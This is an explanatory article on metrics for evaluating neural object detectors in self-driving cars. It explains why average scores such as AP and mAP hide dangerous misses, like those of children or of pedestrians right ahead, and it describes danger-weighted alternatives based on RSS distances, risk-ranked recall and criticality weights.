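# Safety-aware metrics for neural perception: why average accuracy misleads and what could replace it

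## What do perception metrics measure?

A self-driving car uses neural networks to turn camera images and laser scans into a list of the cars, pedestrians and obstacles around it. Perception metrics score this list by comparing it with the objects that were really there. Researchers use them to rank competing networks, and engineers use them to check whether a new version improves on the last. The usual scores average over every object in a large set of recordings, so missing a pedestrian just ahead can lower a network's score no more than missing a parked car at the far end of the street. Safety-aware metrics are meant to correct this by weighting errors according to the harm they could cause. They use most of the same terms as the average scores, and often the same formulas.

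### From sensor to steering

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional driving system as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. For *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a compact version of this chain in CARLA, a driving simulator. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, produces a cloud of points all around the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose perception is being evaluated). A neural network, the detector, turns the cloud into boxes around the other road users. A tracker then links each object's boxes from one moment to the next and estimates the object's speed from the distance its centre has moved. The planner uses the tracked boxes to produce a series of waypoints, the positions the vehicle should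 drive through, and a controller converts these into steering and throttle commands.

This planner receives other traffic only as boxes, so it cannot react to anything the detector left out. As Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) write in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, "an undetected pedestrian is a pedestrian the planner will not brake for". Many newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning that engineers train the whole chain together to drive well. Guan and colleagues note that these systems often still contain structured stages, and the same metrics apply to any stage that outputs boxes.

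For each object, a detector outputs a class (such as car, pedestrian or bicycle), a box and a confidence. A three-dimensional box has a position, a size and a heading, and some detectors add a velocity. The confidence, usually between 0 and 1, ranks the detector's outputs but does not necessarily equal the probability that the object exists. Engineers choose a confidence threshold, called the operating point, and discard every box that scores below it. Schreier and colleagues set theirs at 0.3 and passed an object to the planner only after the tracker had followed it for four frames in a row.

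### Matching boxes to objects

Human annotators draw a box around each real object in the recordings. These boxes are the ground truth, the reference for scoring detections. A program must then match the detections to the objects.

The older rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area or volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, a yearly image-recognition contest that ended in 2012, accepted a detection if its IoU exceeded 50% (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*). KITTI, an early driving dataset, requires 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and bicycles.

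This rule is much stricter for small objects. Suppose a detector places every box 30 cm too far forward. A car 4.5 m long still has an IoU of 4.2/4.8, or 0.875. A pedestrian whose box is 60 cm square has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as missed. If the error were 60 cm, the pedestrian's predicted and true boxes would not overlap at all.

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) therefore matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres instead of by overlap. The dataset holds 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Annotators labelled objects twice a second, and the detection benchmark scores ten classes. A detection matches an object of its class if their centres lie within a set distance on the ground plane, and the benchmark uses thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. When Caesar and colleagues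 applied KITTI's overlap rule to published detectors on this data, all of them scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so the rule could not rank them on those classes.

Under either rule, the program goes through the detections from most to least confident and matches each object to at most one. A detection with a match is a true positive, or hit. A detection without one is a false positive, here also called a phantom, and a real object without a matching detection is a false negative, or miss. Duplicates count as phantoms, so under the VOC rules five detections of one object counted as one hit and four phantoms. Nobody counts true negatives, because there is no natural way to count the empty places where a detector correctly outputs nothing.

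A phantom in this sense can be a real object. Deniz and Koçyiğit point out that the nuScenes class list omits police vehicles, so a detector's score drops when it draws a visually correct box around one.

From these counts come the three basic ratios:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are hits.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found.
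- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean, which lies close to the smaller of the two when they differ widely.

A detector that outputs only one correct box on a busy street has perfect precision but very low recall, while one that covers the scene with boxes can have perfect recall but very low precision.

### Average precision, worked by hand

Precision and recall both change with the operating point. Average precision (AP) covers all operating points, which avoids having to choose one. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes computing precision and recall for the detection with the highest confidence, then for the top two, and so on through the whole list. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

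Take a scene with four real objects and five detections, ranked by confidence, of which the third and the fifth are phantoms.

| Rank | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far | F1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | hit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | phantom | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 | hit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | phantom | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Each row is a possible operating point. Recall rises by a quarter at every hit, so AP adds up a quarter of the precision at each of those rows:

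AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875

The detector misses the fourth object, so its AP cannot exceed 0.75. The phantom in last place does not lower AP, because no hit comes after it. AP also depends strongly on the order of the boxes. If the phantom at rank 3 moves to the top of the list, the precisions at the three hits become 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75, and AP drops to 0.48 although the five boxes are the same.

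Most benchmarks also interpolate, replacing each precision with the highest value found at that recall or any greater one. This leaves the AP of the first ordering unchanged but raises that of the second from 0.48 to 0.56. Benchmarks also sample the curve differently, so an AP figure can be interpreted only with its benchmark's rules. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists 11 recall values for the VOC contest of 2007 and 101 for COCO, a later image dataset that also averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. With 11 samples, the example scores 0.682. From 2010, the VOC organisers used every point on the curve because 11 samples could not distinguish between methods with low scores.

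Mean average precision (mAP) is the AP averaged over the object classes and, on nuScenes, also over the four matching distances. Every class has equal weight, so a rare class such as construction vehicles counts as much as cars.

Because AP is computed over the whole list of detections, it doesn't show where to set the confidence threshold, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* observes. Lowering the threshold can even raise AP. Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their detector's minimum confidence from 0.5 to 0.2 on the nuScenes validation scenes. mAP rose by 0.031, but the number of boxes went from 143,012 to 277,291, so a planner using the longer list would have had to process nearly twice as many.

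Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel and are usually scored by mean IoU. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels correctly labelled as that class, divided by the total number of pixels that were correctly labelled, falsely labelled or missed for that class. Mean IoU is the average over all classes.

### The nuScenes Detection Score

Centre-distance matching ignores whether a box has the right size or points the right way. Caesar and colleagues measure such errors separately, on the detections that lie within 2 m of their object, and combine everything in the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of it is mAP. The other half is the mean of five terms, one for each kind of error:

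NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × mean of (1 − min(1, error))

The translation error is the distance on the ground between the predicted and true centres, in metres. The scale error is 1 minus the IoU of the two boxes after their centres and headings are aligned, so it measures only the difference in size. The orientation error is the difference in heading, in radians, and the velocity error is the difference between predicted and true velocity, in metres per second. The attribute error is the share of wrong labels for states such as sitting or standing. The translation, orientation and velocity errors can exceed 1, which is why they are capped.

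Two detectors from the 2019 paper show what the second half adds. PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, had almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%), but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. Most of the gap comes from velocity. PointPillars had a mean error of 0.32 m/s, while MonoDIS had 1.55 m/s, which is above the cap, so its velocity term was zero. The formula's weighting of different kinds of error is also fairly arbitrary. An error of one metre lowers the score as much as an error of one metre per second or one radian (57 degrees), and larger errors lower it no further. The translation term doesn't depend on direction either, so a box half a metre too near scores the same as one half a metre too far.

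### Criticality, severity and time to collision

None of these quantities involves danger. To measure danger, researchers borrow from the study of traffic conflicts, where the terms are less settled. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) warns that the literature uses "criticality" ambiguously. It defines the term as the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to single objects, defining criticality as the necessity of perceiving an object to avoid a safety-critical situation. The second sense fits perception metrics better because they score objects one by one. In this sense, a pedestrian stepping into the lane ahead is critical, unlike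 a car behind the ego vehicle that is driving away from it.

Severity, or how much harm a collision would do, is separate from the time left to brake. A car has the same time to brake for a traffic cone as for a child at the same spot in the lane, but hitting the child would do far more harm. Some conflict measures, such as the crash indices that Gamerdinger and colleagues review, combine an estimate of severity with the time remaining.

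The most common measure of that time is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time until contact if both parties keep their current velocities. For a car following another vehicle, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car driving at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a truck driving at 10 m/s, has a TTC of 3 seconds. If both drive at 20 m/s, the TTC is infinite, even with a gap of 5 m.

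Time to collision (TTC) is even harder to apply to crossing traffic. Westhofen and colleagues explain that two vehicles' paths may well intersect at a junction, but a model that treats the vehicles as moving points predicts contact only if both reach the same place at the same instant. TTC is therefore infinite in many junction scenes. Accounting for the vehicles' size, or predicting several trajectories for each, partly helps.

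Gamerdinger and colleagues measured how well time-to-collision (TTC) identifies critical pedestrians in simulated accident scenes. Of the pedestrians TTC flagged as critical, 99% were labelled critical, but it flagged only 3% of all those with that label, giving an F1 score of about 0.06. The researchers chose the labelling rules themselves because there was no standard definition, so the figures partly reflect a disagreement between those rules and TTC. The low recall is still plausible, because TTC assumes constant velocity and pedestrians can stop or turn within a step.

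### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

All the detection scores above come from recordings. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines open-loop evaluation as testing on fixed scenarios in which the system's actions do not affect future states. If a detector misses a cyclist for half a second, the miss is counted and the recording continues as the original driver drove it. In closed-loop evaluation, the ego vehicle carries out its plan step by step and the surroundings respond. The same miss may then delay braking, which brings the car closer to the cyclist and changes every later sensor reading. Only closed-loop evaluation can show errors accumulating or a system recovering from them.

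Some evaluations fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks for planners. NAVSIM checks a single planned four-second trajectory for collisions and progress, while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. Bench2Drive sends the vehicle along 220 short routes in CARLA, among simulated traffic that reacts to it. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the ego vehicle move freely and simulates what its sensors would pick up, but the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks, so they will not brake for it.

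### Why the averages became standard

Researchers often evaluate detectors offline, largely because driving tests take much longer. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute their offline metrics, and three days to drive a single detector through a closed-loop benchmark on one graphics card. Road tests are even slower. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that failures mostly come from rare situations, so a team must drive a very large number of miles to measure them. The traffic is also never the same twice. The paper argued that simulators gave only biased estimates of performance on real roads.

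On a fixed dataset, the same detections and the same evaluation program produce the same score anywhere. The VOC organisers designed their contest around this so that laboratories could compare their scores. They released the evaluation software, withheld the annotations of the test images, scored entries on their own server and allowed one entry per method. Caesar and colleagues also published the evaluation code for nuScenes.

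The averages also don't depend on any particular task, which Philion and colleagues give as one reason they are so widely used. Fewer misses and fewer false detections are better whatever a detector is for. Everingham and colleagues considered it an advantage that ranking by confidence shows the trade-off between the two "without defining arbitrary costs on each type of classification error". Such a score still weights errors implicitly, however, since every miss within a class lowers recall by the same amount. The VOC images came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and equal weights are a reasonable default for sorting photographs.

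## Why can a detector with a high average score be unsafe?

Most objects in view on a road pose no danger at any given moment, so equal weights are harder to justify than for sorting photographs. A score such as AP also averages over objects, frames, driving conditions and confidence thresholds, and mAP averages over classes as well. In any of these averages, good results elsewhere can offset a dangerous weakness.

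### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose a ten-second test recording has two annotated frames per second. Counting each object once in every frame where it appears gives 100 instances, 90 of cars and 10 of a single pedestrian. Two detectors each find 95 of the 100 with no false positives, so both have a recall of 0.95. Detector A misses five distant parked cars in one frame each. Detector B misses the pedestrian, who is standing in the lane ahead, in the first five frames where they appear.

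Detector A's misses don't affect how the car should drive, but Detector B's misses last 2.5 seconds. At 30 km/h the car covers 21 m in that time, so if the pedestrian was 30 m away at first, only 9 m remain when B detects them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calculates braking distances using a processing time of 0.4 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.3, which corresponds to a slippery road. With those values the car needs 15 m to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

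Averaging recall over classes would reveal the problem in this short recording. Detector A finds 85 of 90 cars and every instance of the pedestrian, for a mean recall of 0.97, while B finds every car but only half of the pedestrian instances, for a mean of 0.75. On a full benchmark with 10,000 pedestrian instances, the difference almost disappears, because the same five misses lower pedestrian recall by only 0.05 percentage points. If the object in the lane were a stopped car, the two detectors would have equal recall in every class even in this short recording.

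### Most objects are not in the way

Real recordings contain far more harmless objects than dangerous ones. In *Risk Ranked Recall*, Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021) examined 24 sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from self-driving cars. They found that 952 of the 27,973 labelled objects could possibly collide with the ego vehicle before it could stop, even if both accelerated or braked as hard as they could. A detector that missed all 952 but found every other object would still have a recall of 96.6%.

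The danger of missing an object depends on its motion as well as its distance. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) give the example of two cars, one heading straight for the ego vehicle and one driving away from it at a higher speed. AP counts both cars equally.

Feifel and colleagues measured how much this matters for ranking pedestrian detectors. The usual test on CityPersons, a dataset of street images, covers pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Its score is the log-average miss rate, the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-positive rates between 0.01 and 1 per image. They split the clearly visible pedestrians into foreground and background at a height of 190 pixels. A pedestrian of that height is about 22 m away, which is the braking distance they used for 30 km/h,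 with some margin. Only 348 pedestrians were in the foreground, compared with 1,269 in the background.

They then trained four network designs 11 times each. The table gives the mean log-average miss rates in per cent, where lower is better. For the last column, the researchers counted only phantoms that were nowhere near a real pedestrian, because they considered these the most disruptive for driving.

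| Design | Usual test | Background | Foreground | Foreground, stray phantoms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The designs rank in the same order on the usual test as on background pedestrians. On foreground pedestrians, the last-place design moves up to second, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order. There is stronger evidence that MDLA-UP-34 drops from second place to last in the final column, because its interval barely overlaps the others.

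### One long miss counts like many short ones

Benchmarks usually score each frame as a separate image, so a detector that finds an object only in the second half of the frames where it appears has the same mAP as one that finds it in every other frame (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019, *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*). The first detector might find the object too late for the vehicle to brake, while the second finds it within a frame or two.

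Deleting the first five detections of every object from an ordinary detector's output on 120 video clips lowered mAP only from 0.64 to 0.63. But it raised the average delay before a detection, computed at several false-alarm rates, from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. The clips show each object for about 150 frames on average, so the first five hardly affect a score that weights all frames equally. In a separate test, raising the confidence of detections that came more than 20 frames after an object appeared lifted mAP from 0.64 to 0.70 but left the delay almost unchanged, at 8.9 frames.

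The same thing happened with a method designed to save computation by fully analysing only every tenth frame and carrying the results over to the frames between. Its mAP was 0.613, clearly better than the 0.567 of a frame-by-frame detector that Mao and colleagues had trained for only half the usual time. Yet it was slightly slower to detect new objects, with a delay of 11.6 frames against 11.2. The clips come from a general video collection rather than from driving, so the delays may differ in size on roads, but frame-by-frame scoring works the same way on driving video.

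Scattered misses can also be harmful, depending on the tracker. They barely affect a tracker that can bridge a one-frame gap. But if a tracker passes an object on only after four consecutive detections, an object detected in every other frame will never reach the planner. A metric computed only from detections gives both cases the same score.

### Operating points that no vehicle uses

AP and the log-average miss rate both combine results from many confidence thresholds, but a vehicle normally runs its detector at only one. Suppose detector C outputs only correct boxes but never finds more than 80% of pedestrians. Detector D can find all of them, but at every threshold one in five of its boxes is false. Both have an AP of 0.80, yet only D is usable if the vehicle has to find 95% of pedestrians.

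Feifel and colleagues found a similar pattern in their detectors. For each one, they identified the highest threshold at which it missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. This operating point lies towards the ends of the miss-rate curves, where the detectors differed more than in the middle and where the log-average score has little weight. The detector that produced the fewest stray phantoms at this point, 0.48 per image, had the design that ranked last in the usual test. Seven of the 44 detectors still missed a foreground pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01.

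Changing the confidence threshold can also reverse which of two detectors misses fewer pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. With no threshold, the detector ALFNet missed 7% of the pedestrians and the detector CSP missed 13%. With a threshold of 0.25, ALFNet missed 34% and CSP missed 25%. A confidence of 0.25 doesn't mean the same thing for both detectors, so a fair comparison would also need to hold the number of false detections equal. Still, an engineer who picks a detector by its average score and then sets a threshold may end up with the worse one.

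### Weak groups inside a strong class

Medical imaging researchers described the problem of averaging over different kinds of cases early on. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contains unrecognised subgroups on which a model may perform differently. Its main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, air in the chest that can make a lung collapse. The network's overall AUC, the probability that it gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it, was 0.87.

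A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain in the image and 0.77 without one. The network had probably learned to recognise the drains, which were present in 80% of the positive test images. It therefore performed worst on untreated patients, whose lives are most at risk. The same paper reports a hip-fracture network that found 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones.

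*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. But only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians labelled by age were children, so the overall miss rate was 24.3%, close to the rate for adults. If the detectors had missed every child, the overall rate would have risen only to 26.0%.

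The average miss rate rose from 19% by day to 38% at night for adults, and from 41% to 63% for children. The estimate for children at night is uncertain because the dataset made up entirely of night images contains only 68 children. By day, the detectors missed about 17% of both men and women. At night, they missed 33% of men and 37% of women, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when Li and colleagues combined all the images.

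The result for children agrees with older work. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reports that all 24 best-performing methods it tested missed children more often than adults. It suggests that the training images contain too few children, and that children are harder to detect because they are smaller and move in more varied ways. Li and colleagues also found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. If size is the main cause, adding pictures of children to the training data may not close the gap.

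The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. King's College London announced the first results in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), reporting that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for people with light skin. The revised paper finds almost no difference, with average miss rates of 30.2% for light-skinned and 29.7% for dark-skinned pedestrians. Three of the eight detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people. These figures don't support the original claim, but they come from 3,513 labels in a single dataset, so they don't rule out a gap elsewhere.

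An average can hide poor results even for a common group. Khoshkdahan and colleagues computed body posture from annotated joints and found that the detectors did worse on people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. This group made up 31% of the pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.25, its miss rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than that of people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than that of people facing away. The gap persisted when the researchers kept only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so small, distant figures don't explain it. The difference was larger when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, as may happen when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The miss rate was then 21 points higher on average.

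### Groups that nobody has labelled

All these comparisons need labels for each person's group. *PMMA* (2026) notes that few datasets distinguish people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes from other pedestrians, even though people who use these aids are more vulnerable in traffic. Without such labels, nobody can calculate how often a detector misses them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, but rare groups are easy to miss this way. Third, a program can cluster the images by the network's internal features and check whether some clusters have more errors than others. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in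 the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, clustering did not separate the groups usefully.

This is still an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also identifies a weakness of clustering. During training, a network learns to ignore variations irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If these variations cause errors, the network's internal features may not contain enough information to group the affected images. In driving, glare or a dirty lens could plausibly cause the same problem.

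### The case for keeping averages

A detector that is much better on average is usually also better in the cases that matter for safety. In the tests by Feifel and colleagues, one design had the lowest miss rate in both the foreground and the background, under both ways of counting phantoms. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps between groups. In the results of Li and colleagues, the eight detectors rank in nearly the same order by the share of adults they miss as by the share of children, with only two adjacent pairs swapping places.

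A small gap between groups can be misleading. The gap between children and adults was 13 points for CSP and 21 points for a detector called Faster RCNN, but CSP missed half of the children and Faster RCNN missed about a quarter. Faster RCNN is therefore the better choice of the two, despite its larger gap.

The agreement is weaker when detectors have similar scores, as leading entries on a benchmark often do. It can also hide how little an improvement helps some people. YOLOX, another detector in the same study, had a miss rate 21 percentage points lower than MGAN's for adults but only 4 points lower for children.

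Unequal weights also depend on somebody's choices. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weighted cars by their distance, by how close they would pass and by how soon. Each weight needs a limit beyond which it becomes zero, and they tried 1,500 combinations of limits on nine detectors. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations with a strict matching distance of 0.5 m, and in 1,425 with a distance of 4 m. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt the usual rankings, but it also means that a developer could look for limits that favour their own detector. Many of the differences were also tiny. In one example, the detector with the highest AP fell to third place with a weighted score of 0.926, compared with 0.929 for the best.

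Equal weights, by contrast, are the same for everyone and need no tuning, so averages are still worth reporting alongside any new metric. Bansal and colleagues recommend this for their own measure, which followed the same trend as ordinary recall when they varied the confidence threshold.

### What a replacement must do

A better metric has to distinguish errors by their consequences. It should rate detector B below detector A, even if the pedestrian is replaced by a stopped car. It also has to account for phantoms. Bansal and colleagues measure only recall, so a detector that reports phantoms all over the road could get a perfect result. They acknowledge that a vehicle using such a detector might be unable to drive at all.

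A weighted average can still hide the worst cases. Thousands of correctly detected cars with moderate weights can outweigh one pedestrian whom the detector misses for two seconds. Ceccarelli and Montecchi want a single summary number, which makes ranking easier but has this same problem. Feifel and colleagues instead recommend reporting summary scores together with the foreground miss rate and the number of stray phantoms at the chosen operating point. The evidence on children and darkness suggests adding separate results for vulnerable groups and difficult conditions, with the number of cases behind each figure. Reports should also include how long the longest misses last.

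Researchers must also be able to check the metric against real harm. Otherwise, they cannot decide which of 1,500 sets of limits is right. Ordinary recordings are of little use for this. In the 24 sequences that Bansal and colleagues examined, no object was on course to hit the ego vehicle within the time the vehicle needed to stop. Researchers therefore need data that includes collisions, either from simulation or from records of real crashes.

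## How can a metric weight objects by their danger of collision?

A danger-weighted metric needs an estimate of how dangerous each object is and a way to combine those estimates with the hits and misses. The estimates come from the annotated positions and speeds, so researchers can compute them for any recording with good annotations. The four designs below differ in how they define danger, and even more in how far they reduce the result to one number.

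### Safety distances and a single score

In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) describe a metric they first presented at a conference in 2020. It identifies dangerous objects using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. RSS's 34 definitions of safe distances, response times and procedures formalise five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

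For one car following another, the RSS distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

where v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ that of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a bad case. The rear car accelerates at rate a during the whole response time and then brakes only gently, at b₁, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b₂. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 40 m. RSS can therefore flag a car that follows too closely at equal speed, which time to collision cannot. For oncoming traffic, RSS adds up the stopping distances of both cars, and it has a separate formula for the sideways gap.

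Volk and colleagues predict where the ego vehicle and every annotated object will be over the next few seconds, up to 1.1 times the ego vehicle's braking time. A missed object is safety-critical if it comes closer than its RSS distance at any step. Braking takes longer on a wet road, so more objects count as dangerous in rain. The test ignores traffic lights, because a car may fail to stop at a red light.

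The next step estimates harm. The metric approximates the impact speed by treating the collision as head-on, rear-end, side-on or diagonal, and combines it with the type of road user to choose a factor:

- 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect
- 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries
- 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries
- 0 for a high probability of death.

The lowest factor in a frame multiplies that frame's score, so one missed cyclist can reduce it to zero.

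The score being multiplied comes from older measures of detection quality. The detection score averages MODA, which is 1 minus the ratio of misses and phantoms to real objects, and MODP, which is the mean IoU of the matched boxes. The tracking score is a similar average, in which a position error below 0.8 m (about one pedestrian step) carries no penalty and an error above 2.5 m scores zero. Engineers choose how much weight detection and tracking get in the final score S, which runs from 0 to 1.

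Two further corrections apply. One makes the overlap check stricter for nearby objects. It first rates how well the detected box covers the real object, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then multiplies the IoU by

½ × [1 + f − (1 − f)(1 − d)]

where f is the cover rating and d is the distance as a fraction of the evaluation range. A rating of 0.5 halves the IoU of an object right beside the ego vehicle but takes only a quarter off at the edge of the range. The other correction penalises late detection. Its factor falls from 1 to 0 as the average delay, counted from the moment an object enters the danger zone, grows from 0.1 seconds to the ego vehicle's full braking time. Delays longer than the mean count double.

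Volk and colleagues illustrate the metric with a KITTI scene that contains nine objects. The detector finds five of them and reports no phantom objects, so precision is 100% and recall is 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course, which gives S = 0. The researchers created this collision course by raising the speeds in the original recording.

They also ran three image-based detectors on KITTI recordings and on simulated drives:

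| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | YOLOv3 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| KITTI | Faster RCNN | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| KITTI | RRC | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Motorway | YOLOv3 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Motorway | Faster RCNN | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Motorway | RRC | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Country road | YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
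| Country road | Faster RCNN | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Country road | RRC | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The safety score differs most from precision on the motorway, where RRC has a precision of 0.89 and a safety score of 0.19. This gap alone doesn't justify a new metric, because RRC's recall of 0.04 already shows that it misses most objects. The comparison between detectors is more informative, because YOLOv3 found nearly six times as many objects on the motorway as RRC but had a lower safety score. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC detected the fewest objects overall but the most objects relevant to a collision.

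The country road scores are harder to explain. All three detectors score well because the scene contains only two objects, one of them too far away to matter. But MODA cannot exceed recall if both cover the same objects, so RRC's detection score should be at most (0.14 + 1)/2, or 0.57, yet it is 0.79. The calculation must have left out the distant object or averaged the frames in a way that the published formula doesn't show.

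Volk and colleagues also attach verbal ratings to S, and these are generous. They rate a score between 0.4 and 0.6 as "good, low probability of minor injuries", but a frame can score 0.5 even when the detector misses someone who would be seriously injured.

### Separate recall for each level of risk

Risk Ranked Recall, the metric of Bansal and colleagues, has no weights and no total. It sorts the annotated objects into three ranks and reports recall for each rank separately. The ranks depend on what could happen before the ego vehicle can stop, a time given by

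time to stop = (v + a × l) / a + l

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, a the strongest possible braking (7.5 m/s²) and l the computing delay (0.1 seconds). At 50 km/h this comes to about 2 seconds.

An object is ranked "imminent" if its box would overlap the ego vehicle's within that time if both kept their present velocity and heading. It is ranked "potential" if the two could collide when both may accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 7.5 m/s². All other objects fall into the third rank. To test for a potential collision, the program draws a circle around the expected position of the ego vehicle and another around that of the object, each with a radius of ½at², which is 15 m after 2 seconds. It then checks whether the circles come close enough for the two to touch. These circles are a simple form of reachable set, which other researchers use to derive zones where a missed object can or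 cannot matter.

Bansal and colleagues also changed the rule for a hit, counting an object as found if detected boxes cover at least 80% of its area in the image, regardless of its class. Two pedestrians close together both count as found if one large box encloses them, since the vehicle would brake for that box anyway. A flaw in this rule is that a single box around the whole image would count as finding every object.

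In their tests with three networks, recall for the potential rank changed less than ordinary recall when they shrank the input images. With its smallest images, YOLOv3 needs 28% of the computation and 44% of the running time that it needs with its largest. They suggest adding a small, fast network to the safety-critical part of a perception system. The evidence for this is weak because the ranked figures used the lenient cover rule, while ordinary recall required an IoU of 0.8. Some of the stability may therefore come from the matching rule rather than the ranking by danger.

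### Weights from distance, path and time

The object criticality model of Ceccarelli and Montecchi gives every object a continuous weight instead of a rank. The calculation treats the ego vehicle as stationary and moves the object along a straight line at the relative velocity of the two. This yields three quantities: the present distance, the distance at which the object will pass, and the time until it gets there. Each becomes a value between 0 and 1 through the same formula,

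κ = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²)

where x is the quantity and Z its limit. With a distance limit of 30 m, for example, a car 15 m away gets 0.75 and a car 30 m away gets 0. The three values then combine into the object's weight:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance) × (1 − κ_path) × (1 − κ_time)

A single high value makes the weight high. If the object is moving away, or has exactly the same velocity as the ego vehicle, the path and time values are zero and the weight depends only on distance. If the object's velocity is unknown, the metric sets both values to 1 as a precaution.

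Ceccarelli and Montecchi distinguish safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, from reliability, the ability to keep driving without needless interruptions. Each gets its own measure:

- Safety-weighted recall = sum of κ′ over hits / sum of κ over hits and misses
- Reliability-weighted precision = sum of κ over hits / sum of κ′ over hits and phantoms

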